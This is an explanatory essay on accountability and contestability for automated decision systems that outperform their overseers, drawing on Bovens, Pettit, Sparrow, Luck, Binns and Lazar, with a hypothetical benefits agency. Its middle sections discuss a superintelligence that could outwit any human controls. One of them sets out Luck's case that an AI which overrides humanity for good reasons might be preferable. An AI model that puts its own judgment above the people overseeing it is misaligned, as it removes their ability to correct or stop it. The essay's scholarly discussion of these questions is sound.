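# Contesting and holding to account automated systems that exceed human expertise

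## Accountability when the system knows more than its overseers

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people, or produces the output that in practice determines it. Courts, employers, lenders and welfare agencies use such systems. The operator is the agency or company that runs the system and is legally responsible for its decisions. Overseers are those responsible for monitoring, correcting or stopping the system, such as a supervisor inside the agency, an auditor, a regulator, a tribunal or a parliament. The person affected is anyone whose rights, money, work, safety or opportunities the decision changes.

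Overseers have usually had less expertise than those they oversee. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they still question them. Software can make the difference much larger, because a system may outperform every official who might check it, produce outputs in seconds and handle more cases than any tribunal could hear. The capability gap is the difference between what a system can do in its domain and what its overseers can do or check. People who design appeal procedures and supervisory bodies have to work out how a person can challenge a decision, and how the public can hold the operator to account, despite this gap.

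### A relation between an actor and a forum

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue in government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist.

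Each part of the definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. An agency that publishes figures when it chooses to is under no obligation. An agency that puts its source code on a website is being transparent, which helps any forum that later takes an interest, but no particular body has to examine the code. If a bad report could have no consequences, Bovens counts the reporting as only supplying information. The consequences need only be possible, and they need not be formal. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. The consequences can also be indirect, as when an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency.

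In Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor is an official or an organisation. Software can't fill that role because nobody can fine a program or make it resign. The operator is the actor who must explain and justify the decisions, however large a part the software plays in making them.

### One refusal and the whole system

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year and refuses 30,000. Its officials are wrong in 8% of cases and its decision system in 3%, so handing the claims to the system cuts errors from 8,000 a year to 3,000. The remaining errors are 1,800 wrong refusals and 1,200 wrong awards. People contest 3,000 refusals, 900 of which are wrong.

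| Outcome under the system | Claims | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awarded | 70,000 | 1,200 |
| Refused and contested | 3,000 | 900 |
| Refused and not contested | 27,000 | 900 |
| All claims | 100,000 | 3,000 |

(The example stipulates which decisions are wrong. How anyone could establish an error when nobody is more expert than the system is a harder matter.)

Contestation means challenging a decision, or the rule or system behind it, with a chance of changing it. An arrangement is contestable if it makes effective contestation possible. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) insist in *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations from an American workshop on government systems, that contestability takes more than transparency or an explanation. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, distinguish it from two narrower ideas in computer science.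 "Recourse" tells a refused applicant which facts about herself she would have to change to get a different output, and so assumes that the refusal was correct. "Appeal", as used in that literature, corrects a decision based on faulty or incomplete data. Contestability also requires a way for the person to object and a process for reviewing the decision. The law already requires some of this. Due process under the United States Constitution often requires that people be able to contest government decisions about them, and the European Union's data protection regulation grants a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

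Lyons and colleagues also read 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it exists to protect individuals. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what the public thinks. They do reflect how people usually frame the subject, as one person contesting one decision.

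That frame leaves out most of the errors in the example. Half of the wrong refusals never reach a reviewer. According to Landau and colleagues, people let a bad decision stand because they cannot pay a lawyer, because free legal services are short of capacity, or because the procedure takes time away from work or from caring for someone. The 1,200 wrong awards are even less likely to reach a reviewer, since a person who receives money by mistake has little reason to complain. Even if reviewers judged every contested case perfectly, contesting individual decisions would correct only 900 of the 3,000 errors.

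The kind of error also affects who can detect it. Landau and colleagues list several kinds: bad training data, software that misstates the applicable law, wrong or missing facts about one individual, an official who misreads the machine's recommendation, and the mistakes a probabilistic tool makes even when everyone does their job correctly. A wrong date in a medical file concerns one claimant, who may be the best person to spot it. Software that misstates the legal test for disability produces many wrong refusals, but each claimant sees only her own.

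Individual cases can still expose a general fault. *Challenging the Machine*, a Lawfare article from the same workshop, gives this as a reason to make automated systems contestable. It also shows how hard it can be to begin a challenge. One participant, who has severe physical disabilities and needs intensive help every day, described trying to challenge the decisions of Idaho's Medicaid agency after it began using an automated process to assess need.

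Holding the whole system to account means asking whether the agency should be using it, how often it is wrong and about whom, and who pays for the wrong awards. No single claimant's case raises these questions. In Bovens's terms, the forum for them is a parliament, an audit office, a regulator, or a court that hears a challenge to the rule itself. Claimants whom the system has treated correctly also have a stake in the answers, because in republican political theory, being subject to another's uncontrolled power is domination even if no one uses that power.

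People can contest a system before it makes any decisions. Landau and colleagues want the government to notify the public before it adopts an automated system, so that people can challenge the design before it harms large numbers of them. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) also finds research on contesting design choices in advance, alongside work on challenges after the event. Bovens would call most of this participation, because accountability in his sense concerns past conduct. An agency that consulted widely before it bought the system must still account for the 3,000 errors afterwards.

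### What exceeding human expertise can mean

The invented agency's system exceeds human expertise in the modest sense that it makes fewer errors on one task, by an agreed measure, than the people who used to do the work. It might do this with a points table that any claimant could check by hand. A second, much larger claim is that a system surpasses experts across a whole domain, including the parts nobody has measured. A third is that no person can follow the system's reasoning. These claims are independent, but evidence for one is often presented as if it settled the others.

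Mathematics provided clear cases in 2026 because software can check a proof written in a suitable form. In August, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on an attempt to resolve the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Claude did not resolve it but produced a new result along the way. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work, and a version in Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable proofs, passed the standard validation tool.

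Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude's help and which ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Human experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. This is strong evidence that a person and a model together did what experts had failed to do in more than 160 years. It is weaker evidence about the model alone, because Alpöge chose the approach.

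Whether AI surpasses mathematicians across all of mathematics is less clear. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced claimed results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 major open problems it was given. That is far more than any mathematician could produce, but it leaves over nine-tenths of the problems unsolved. Mathematicians also have to write proofs that their colleagues can use. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) cites a senior mathematician who said one paper was so unintelligible that a journal editor would have binned it. Success in proving theorems also shows little about ability in other work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI) raises the possibility that the ability does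 not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

Many systems that now make decisions about people have not been shown to outperform experts, even in the modest sense. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges have consulted in sentencing, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which COMPAS did no better than untrained volunteers who had minimal information. An operator who wants deference on grounds of accuracy should first have to demonstrate that accuracy with a direct comparison, rather than a theorem, between the system and the officials it replaces on the task in question.

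### Gaps in knowledge, speed and volume

Where a system really does outperform its overseers, the capability gap has three parts, and they call for different remedies.

The knowledge gap is the overseer's inability to tell a good output from a bad one by examining it. Sometimes the cause is opacity, meaning that people could follow the reasoning if they had access to it, but someone is hiding it or they lack the tools to read it. Rost's example is COMPAS, a simple statistical model whose workings were inaccessible because the developer claimed them as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the tool, subject to restrictions that included written warnings about its limitations. As Rost points out, the warnings acknowledged the problem without solving it, whereas disclosure would have solved it.

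Incomprehensibility is the condition in which people could not follow the reasoning even with full access. The Riemann proof is the nearest thing to a real example. Its code is public and dozens of people have compiled it, yet the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Its author, Alpöge, acknowledged that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to explain the proof's new ideas, and they may well succeed, in which case the proof was only temporarily incomprehensible. Still, it shows that people can have full access to reasoning without understanding it, and disclosure does not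 help an overseer in that position. Rost regards only incomprehensibility as a structural threat to legitimacy, because it undermines what liberals call the publicity requirement, that competent members of the public be able to tell whether they are governed legitimately.

A forum can also receive an explanation that it understands but that does not match the reasoning behind the result. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, appeared in September 2026 as a paper with a machine-checked Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution. If so, the result was right, but the paper explained a different argument. A benefits agency could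 similarly send a refusal letter whose reasons differ from those behind the decision, and it would have no software to detect the mismatch.

The speed gap is the difference between the time a system needs to act and the time an overseer needs to check. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents took eleven days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic says that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, while the agents checked one another's statements. Nobody had to act on the theorem before it was reviewed, so reviewers could take as long as they liked. A benefits system that stops a payment as soon as it produces its output leaves no time for review. The agency can often create that time by holding the decision for a week, but the gap remains for decisions that cannot wait.

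Waiting does not narrow the volume gap, which is the difference between the number of cases a system handles and the number its overseers can examine. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers in a single day. Four days later, Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had confirmed whether the formal statements matched the original problems. They also found that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. The invented agency's 100,000 decisions amount to 400 a day over 250 working days, including 120 refusals a day. More reviewers would narrow the volume gap but would not close the knowledge gap, because officials who are wrong in 8% of cases would be reviewing the work of a system that is wrong in 3%.

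Rost argues that a large enough knowledge gap between a system and its overseers damages every part of accountability at once. He draws a comparison with central banks, which publish minutes, testify before legislatures and depend on politicians for appointments. If the minutes are uninformative, a committee can still question the governor or decline to reappoint him. Each check can cover for another because legislators, with help from staff economists, can judge for themselves whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. If they couldn't, all the checks would weaken together.

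This conceptual argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligent authority that might evade sanctions altogether, so it applies only in part to a benefits agency. Parliament can still impose sanctions through the agency's budget, its contract with the software supplier and the minister's job, however capable the software is. But a parliament that cannot tell an error rate of 3% from one of 8% has no sound basis for deciding when to use these sanctions.

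## Republican political theory and control over a more capable decider

Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, holds that people can be unfree even under a ruler who never makes a mistake. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) counts Machiavelli, John Locke and Mary Wollstonecraft among the tradition's earlier figures. The philosopher Philip Pettit is its best-known living one. A republican would welcome the drop in the invented benefits agency's error rate from 8% to 3% of decisions, but would still ask who controls the agency's power over claimants.

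### Why a kind master still dominates

Republicans object to the more familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, that people are free to the extent that nobody obstructs them. They give the case of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. On the familiar view this slave is free, yet the master could interfere at any time, and the slave, who knows it, takes care to keep him in a good mood. Hamilton takes a similar example from Pettit, in which a spouse heaps praise on a belligerent partner to avoid the partner's temper.

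*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense when the more powerful party can choose it at will and nothing forces that choice to follow the interests of the person affected, as she herself judges them. It need not be random or unreasonable. A kind master may never interfere, or may follow the slave's interests closely when he does, but he still dominates the slave because nothing forces him to act this way.

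In later work, Pettit writes of "uncontrolled" interference, meaning interference that the person subjected to it does not control. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains this with Pettit's image of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse is not free, because it wanders only as long as the rider allows. Control also explains why some interference leaves freedom intact. Pettit mentions an alcoholic who may thank you for locking the drinks cupboard. If he can have the key back when he asks, you have limited his options without dominating him. But if you keep the key because you think you know his interests better, you are acting paternalistically, which Pettit counts as domination.

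Suppose the director of the benefits agency can change the system's threshold for refusal at will and can ignore complaints. A claimant who has correctly received an award still depends on the director's goodwill for next month's rent, so she may not complain about a rude assessor. If the law fixed the threshold and a court could enforce it, she would receive the same payment without that dependence. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so the agency can reduce it without eliminating it.

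### Voting and contesting

Pettit values democracy because it can protect people from domination, including by the state. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) therefore defines democracy by its goal of empowering ordinary people, rejecting the usual definition in political science, which is a system that selects its rulers by competitive elections. Identifying democracy with elections encourages populists to treat an election as the will of the people, an idea that Pettit (2024), in *Democracy*, calls obscure and dangerous because it invites majority tyranny.

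Pettit's alternative has two dimensions, electoral and "contestatory". Pettit (2002) observes in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that few of us would call a regime democratic if it held impeccable elections but had no viable opposition or independent courts.

The second dimension matters for disability claimants because they are a minority of voters. A system that more than halves the agency's errors may be popular even if the remaining errors fall mostly on people with one rare illness. Those people can be outvoted, and no claimant can reverse her own refusal by voting. Contestation lets one person or a small group make the state answer to them. In the passages Sparrow quotes, Pettit suggests that a decision is not arbitrary when people can "more or less effectively" contest it if they find that it does not answer to their interests or ideas. He wants people from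 every part of society to be able to bring such challenges, both for themselves and for the groups they belong to.

This requires more than a hearing, but it does not give every claimant a veto, because then no claim could ever be refused. Sparrow describes the republican condition as power being "hostage to reason". The government must give citizens reasons they accept, and something must stop it if it fails to convince them. As a last resort, citizens can overthrow it.

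### Sparrow on friendly superintelligence

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applies this theory to superintelligence, meaning an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Many people who fear that such a system would destroy humanity hope to design one that is friendly. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks this lucky outcome would be a disaster for human freedom. Luck sets out the argument in steps:

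1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If domination is unwelcome in this way, we should hope that nobody ever creates a friendly superintelligence.
4. So we should hope that nobody ever creates one.

The first two premises rest on Pettit's account of freedom. The third needs more support, because Sparrow has to show that a system would dominate us even if it were friendly. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any humans who tried to limit its power. If they are right, it could interfere in our choices and we could not control whether it did.

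Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator. He also considers a system that asks us what we want and carries out our decisions, as an executive serves a legislature. He finds some merit in this idea, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But a superintelligence that listened to us would still not be under our control, because we could not stop it if its reasons failed to convince us.

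The defender can also propose a guarantee that the system will never want to harm us. Sparrow replies that it could still harm us if it did want to, so we would remain subject to its whims. In his view, we would be free only if the system were unable to act against our interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could not want to. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, or that a system with such limits would count as a genuine agent. He also warns that a machine with a fixed idea of our interests might keep serving that idea after our own idea of them had changed.

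Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. People living with a superintelligence would have reason to pander to it, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. He concludes that if the risk of superintelligence is real, concern for freedom gives us a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

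Anyone who accepts Pettit's definition will find Sparrow's answer about the benevolent dictator hard to reject. His answer to the guarantee is less secure, because it is odd to say that we are subject to the whims of a system that really could not form the wish to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He could develop his warning about fixed ideas further. Pettit requires power to follow people's interests as they themselves judge them, and people change their minds, so a system locked to one conception of our interests might be perfectly safe and still be outside our control.

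None of this applies directly to the benefits agency's software, which cannot stop a minister from switching it off. But Rost warns that a formal power to override a system is of little use to people who cannot exercise it in practice, and a minister can be in that position even with ordinary software.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck concentrates on the third premise, the step from not wanting domination to not wanting the friendly superintelligence. He tests it by replacing the superintelligence with God. The test requires only that God be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the superintelligence, and able to intervene in our lives, though perhaps never doing so.

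Sparrow's reasons then apply to God as well. God's goodness does not give us control over God's power, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also want God not to exist. The comparison also weakens Sparrow's doubt about limits on what an agent can desire, because a perfectly good God could not desire evil, and people do not usually conclude that God is not an agent.

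Luck finds no relevant difference between God and the machine, so he keeps the third premise and revises the first. He imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humanity to a life of luxury, and humanity, corrupted by it, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one future, the system cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the system can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck judges the second future better, even though the system dominates us. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He draws support from Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter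 more.

Sparrow argues convincingly that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and Luck does not dispute this. Luck shows that we might still have reason to want the system, because something else might matter more than avoiding domination. Sparrow also allows for this possibility, accepting that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets.

The comparison with God is weaker than it first appears. It poses no problem for a republican who is content to wish that God did not exist. Luck also stipulates that God is good, whereas people who build a machine have to find out whether it is good. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. His two futures are also less damaging to republicans than he suggests. In the better future, the system protects aliens from human domination, so a republican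 who counts the aliens' freedom could prefer that future without ranking any other value above freedom.

The example of parents does not easily apply to adults either, as Luck acknowledges, because children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. Children also grow up, and a court can intervene against a cruel parent. A benefits agency that claimed to dominate people only for the right reasons would be asking claimants to trust its reasons, when they need some way to check them.

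### The case for rule by automation

Claimants also depend on human officials, who have moods and grudges. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that governments can make society freer and more equal by using automated systems to avoid the need for human discretion. They think such government realises the rule of law more fully. Hamilton reports three reasons they give for thinking it reduces domination.

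One argument is that software cannot be a dominating agent because it has no will or intentions. A claimant facing an official has to wonder what he wants, but she has no such worry about a points table. This is plausible for software that applies fixed rules, but it would fail for Sparrow's superintelligence, which has desires of its own. This argument and Sparrow's could both be right, since they concern different machines.

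Sparks and Jayaram also argue that automation removes the discretion officials use when they apply laws and policies. It removes discretion from the official at the counter, but somebody still decides how the system works. In the invented agency, a caseworker with a grudge might wrongly refuse a few dozen people a year. Whoever sets the system's threshold can raise the refusal rate from 30% to 31% and refuse another 1,000. The public may find one published threshold easier to control than hundreds of caseworkers. But if the threshold is secret, automation has given more discretion to fewer people.

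Their remaining reason is that software is free of the biases that come from hunger, pride or a bad mood. This is a good argument that software decides consistently, but a master who treats all his slaves alike still dominates them. Software can also be consistently biased. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) describes a Dutch childcare benefits system that was likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as a higher fraud risk because its training data was biased. That system only assisted officials, so it was not fully automated rule.

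Sparks and Jayaram defend automation only under certain conditions. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, they want citizens to have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge the decisions and the algorithm does not merely transmit the will of its creators. In government, they want the people's representatives to implement the system and citizens to be able to contest its decisions by appealing to a human authority or another automated system.

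Hamilton argues that AI already threatens republican freedom, but he sees his view as complementing theirs because of these conditions. His evidence comes from advertising and social media. A man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted adverts don't reveal the surprise to his partner. Nobody has interfered with him, yet he has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm he cannot control. Hamilton also gives a political example, in which OpenAI cut off the ChatGPT access of a man who had built a chatbot to run for mayor. He thinks the decision may have been reasonable, but it meant that a private company removed a candidate from an election.

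Hamilton rejects the objection that people can simply leave these platforms, arguing that leaving can mean giving up most of the internet, including the parts people need for work. People who do leave still live under politicians and laws that the platforms have influenced. The argument is stronger for the benefits agency, because a disabled claimant cannot take her claim to another agency.

Hamilton's cases are better evidence of uncontrolled power than of harm, and he concedes that recent research has dispelled some fears about social media. On a republican view, the capacity to interfere is enough for domination. But if every adjustment to software counts as domination, the concept is no help in distinguishing an awkward advert from a lost income. Maas avoids this problem by focusing on the choices people need to function as equals in society, which would clearly include choices that depend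 on a disability benefit.

If the conditions in the case for automation are met, automation can free claimants from the whims of individual officials. Whether claimants are then less dominated overall depends on who controls the people who specify the system.

### The system, the operator or the developer

Hamilton writes sometimes that algorithms dominate people and sometimes that companies do. For someone designing a remedy, the difference matters a great deal.

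In a dissertation written at Delft University of Technology, Maas attributes power to the people who develop and deploy a system, called its "shapers", and contrasts them with the people it affects. Maas draws on Cristiano Castelfranchi, who holds that if I need you to act before I can reach my goal, you have power over me. A loan applicant, for example, needs the bank's approval. Software may produce the answer, but it does so on terms that the developers and the bank have chosen. How far they dominate her depends on whether she could try another bank, how badly she needs the loan and whether she can hold anyone to account. A benefits claimant has only one agency to apply to and may need the money for food, so how far she is dominated depends almost entirely on whether she can hold anyone to account.

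Castelfranchi's idea also applies to a chain of dependence. The claimant depends on the agency, which may in turn depend on the company that supplies its software, so the agency or the company could hold the uncontrolled power.

| Who holds uncontrolled power | How it would show in the benefits agency | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system | It pursues aims of its own and officials cannot stop it | Not installing it, or keeping a working means of shutting it down |
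| The agency | Its director can move the threshold or ignore a tribunal | Legal limits on the threshold, and rulings that bind the agency |
| The developer | Its engineers can change how the software scores an illness, and the agency cannot check or refuse the change | Contract terms and regulation covering updates, outside audits, and a realistic way to change supplier |

Suppose an update to the software an agency uses to score claims lowers the scores of people whose illness comes and goes, and the agency refuses another 600 of them a year. One claimant appeals, and a tribunal orders the agency to pay her. The agency pays, but it refuses the next person with the same illness because the software hasn't changed. Fining the agency would help if it could make the developer correct the update. It can't do that if the developer can keep the scoring secret and no rival could take over the work.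 But if the agency's director requested the change to save money, punishing the developer would leave the director free to order the same thing from someone else.

The agency should remain legally answerable in both cases, because a claimant should not have to investigate a software contract before she complains. The cases differ in where Parliament or a regulator has to act next.

Maas also considers three accounts of what makes this power possible. If the problem is that people lack control over a particular system, the remedy is transparency, public involvement and regulation. If digital systems merely worsen the oppression of already marginalised groups, the remedy is to address that injustice directly. Maas prefers the third account, in which the problem is an economic order that leaves innovators largely free to release new technology before the public can control it. Maas points out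 that ChatGPT disrupted the work of teachers and scriptwriters, who are not generally a marginalised group.

This last account explains why a society can keep meeting the same problem with each new product, but it is less useful to someone running a benefits agency. It implies that potential successful innovators dominate everyone in a digital society. An agency cannot reform the economic order, but it can refuse to buy a system, and legislators can write the rules on benefits before the software arrives. For the agency, lack of control over the particular system is the more practical starting point.

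Maas calls the proposal "design for non-domination". Designers would treat freedom from domination as an explicit aim, and legislators would give the people affected some power over the designers. Maas wants checks from outside the organisation because a dictator can be entirely open about his plans and consult widely while still choosing whom to invite and which advice to take. One proposal is that the law should place an independent party, trained in involving the public, inside the design process. This party would suggest whom to include and check what the developers did with their views, and participants could contest the result. Maas presents these ideas as preliminary and leaves open how much weight developers should have to give each objection.

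### An appeal by someone who cannot judge the decision

Pettit's wording implies that people contest a decision when they *find* that it does not answer to their interests. If a claimant cannot tell a good refusal from a bad one, it is unclear what a right of appeal gives her, even though such a right looks like the control that republicans want.

In the invented agency, 6% of all refusals are wrong, compared with 30% of the 3,000 that people contest. So these claimants have some idea of which refusals are mistaken. If they had none and appealed at random, a perfect tribunal would correct only about 180 errors in 3,000 appeals, instead of 900.

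Now suppose the tribunal cannot tell either, and in effect tosses a coin. It would correct about 90 wrong refusals and turn about 1,410 correct ones into wrong awards. Claimants could disturb the agency's decisions, but nothing would force those decisions to follow claimants' interests. The agency would still lose half its appeals, which might look like strict oversight.

A claimant can do better than this without understanding the whole system. She knows things about her own life that the system may have wrong, such as how many days a week she can walk to the shop. She can also object to what the rules count, for example by arguing that the test should not ignore pain, however accurately the software applies it. Pettit's condition refers to interests as the people affected judge them, and a more accurate system does not take away her authority on that subject. She is in a much weaker position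 if the refusal rests on a statistical pattern across thousands of medical files that neither she nor her doctor can assess.

Somebody else could assess it for the claimant. People rely on lawyers and doctors in other disputes without feeling that they have lost control of their case. But Maas holds that third-party control is not enough, because the people subject to a power must somehow control it themselves. An expert whom the agency appoints and can dismiss would only be another person the claimant depends on. An adviser who works for a claimants' organisation, and whom its members can replace, comes closer to giving them control.

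A right of appeal therefore counts as republican control to the extent that someone who answers to the claimants can tell good decisions from bad ones, and the agency has to act on that person's findings. The same applies to Parliament's power to shut the system down. Members who can't judge the system's performance may shut it down and bring back officials who make 5,000 more mistakes a year. Republicans can accept some extra mistakes for the sake of freedom, but they have good reason to reduce them by making the overseers better informed.

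### Questions for the benefits agency

A republican inspecting the agency would want answers to questions like these:

- Who can change the threshold for refusal, and whose agreement do they need?
- If the developer changed the scoring tomorrow, would anyone at the agency notice, and could they reject the change?
- Could the agency stop using the system next month and still pay people on time?
- Can claimants with the same illness challenge the rule that affects them all, as well as their individual refusals?
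- When a claimant cannot judge a decision herself, who can judge it for her, and who can dismiss that person?
- If the agency loses a case, must it look again at the people it refused for the same reason?
- Would a claimant who already has an award feel safe making a complaint?

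## Liberal political theory and reasons the public can judge

Liberals who follow the American political philosopher John Rawls start with the reasons the benefits agency could give for using its power, whereas republicans start with who controls that power. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls held that political power is fully proper only when it is used under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. A tax is therefore not illegitimate just because one stubborn taxpayer objects to it.

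Rawls wanted such a test because people in a free society go on disagreeing about religion and morality, however carefully they think. If a law rests on one contested doctrine, people who reject the doctrine are ruled by those who believe it. Public reason is the requirement to justify common rules on grounds that reasonable people share. The philosopher David Estlund gives the example that even if the Pope had direct access to God's will and Catholic doctrine were true, nobody would be entitled to coerce atheists on the basis of that doctrine.

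### What a bank can say to a refused customer

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies this idea to software. In the paper's example, a bank's credit-scoring system refuses a customer a loan, and she demands a justification. The bank explains how the system works and why it suits the purpose, but she may reject the explanation. The bank might appeal to the system's past success, the science behind a psychometric test or even divine providence, and she might doubt any of these. If the bank's standards always prevail, the procedure merely approves what the bank has already decided, but if the customer's always prevail, she can block even the most accurate and careful system. Binns proposes that both sides argue from principles that all reasonable people could accept.

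Those principles have to cover evidence as well as values. Some online lenders look at how fast an applicant scrolls through their website and whether she uses capital letters correctly. Even if these habits correlate with repayment, she can ask whether a correlation that nobody can explain is good enough evidence, and whether it is fair to judge her by how other people behaved.

Rawls meant public reason mainly for constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, so it doesn't obviously apply to a loan decision or a single disability claim. Binns draws on later versions that cover decision-making power in general, including that of private companies.

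Shared principles also leave many questions open. Suppose the invented agency could cut its wrong refusals from 1,800 to 1,000 a year by lowering its threshold, but wrong awards would rise from 1,200 to 2,500. Some reasonable people would accept 500 more errors overall to spare 800 disabled people a wrongful refusal, and others would not. Public reason rules out a threshold that punishes an unpopular religion, but it doesn't settle which of these two thresholds the agency should use. Someone has to make that decision, and claimants can ask what gives that person the right to make it.

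### From power to a duty to explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates whether a choice is made legitimately from whether it is a good one. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Even well-meant power exposes people to a risk of wrongful interference, sets some people above their moral equals, and gives a society less say over the terms of its common life. A good enough result could outweigh these complaints without answering them. To answer them when the stakes are high, those who govern need a good purpose, a proper procedure and a right to govern.

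Under a proper procedure, officials stay within set limits and apply public rules consistently. People can see and answer the evidence behind a decision against them, and they or their representatives can challenge the officials and eventually replace them. The right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, and Lazar rejects the view that competence alone confers it.

Lazar derives the publicity requirement from this. He thinks a state that uses its power for good ends could still be neither legitimate nor properly authorised if its citizens cannot possibly find out whether it keeps to its procedures or who put its officials in charge. Citizens cannot challenge a breach they cannot detect. Equality also depends partly on how people understand their relationship, so in his view someone who cannot tell whether others are treating her as an equal does not have equality. Finally, authorisation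 resembles consent, which is worth little if the person giving it doesn't know what she is agreeing to or cannot tell whether it is still in force.

Lazar illustrates the last point with a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger who says he is a constable orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. A real constable's order would give you a reason to do it, but since nobody can check this man's appointment, Lazar doubts that his order gives you any reason.

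The example supports only part of the requirement. A public register would solve the town's problem even if residents did not know how the computer made its choice. The need for explanation follows more clearly from what Lazar says about procedure. To check whether the agency refused a claim under the rule that Parliament passed, people have to know which rule the software applied. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices that they had to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have used.

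Lazar holds that an agency owes its explanations first to the whole political community, because it acts in everyone's name. Many other writers hold that it owes them mainly to the people it makes decisions about. On Lazar's view, if the agency rightly refuses a claimant but uses an unauthorised process, she may have no complaint of her own, but the public still does. The agency therefore need not volunteer an account of all 30,000 refusals, provided that it could give one if asked, and it can often explain the whole system instead. A reasonably competent citizen has to be able to follow the explanation. If publishing the details would help people cheat, the agency can explain them to elected representatives in private.

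Lazar wants to know the rules, evidence and human choices behind a decision, and how the authority to make it traces back to the public. He does not require a technical account of how a model computes its output. This helps him answer the objection that officials' minds are opaque too, because an institution can show which procedure and evidence its officials used without reading their thoughts.

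Lazar would still count it as a loss if nobody could follow the model. Someone who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the same is true of a community that relies on mystifying processes for its collective decisions. But he treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so this loss need not rule out the software.

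### Information without reasons

An agency could publish its source code, the numerical weights in its model and anonymised copies of every file, and still not give people the reasons for its decisions. Legislators and researchers could use this material to decide whether to change the law, but a claimant might read all of it and still not know why she lost. She has access to the reasons when she can see how the law and the facts of her case led to the decision.

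The agency can also give her the reasons without making her information public. Her medical file should stay private, but the agency can still tell her which part of it mattered.

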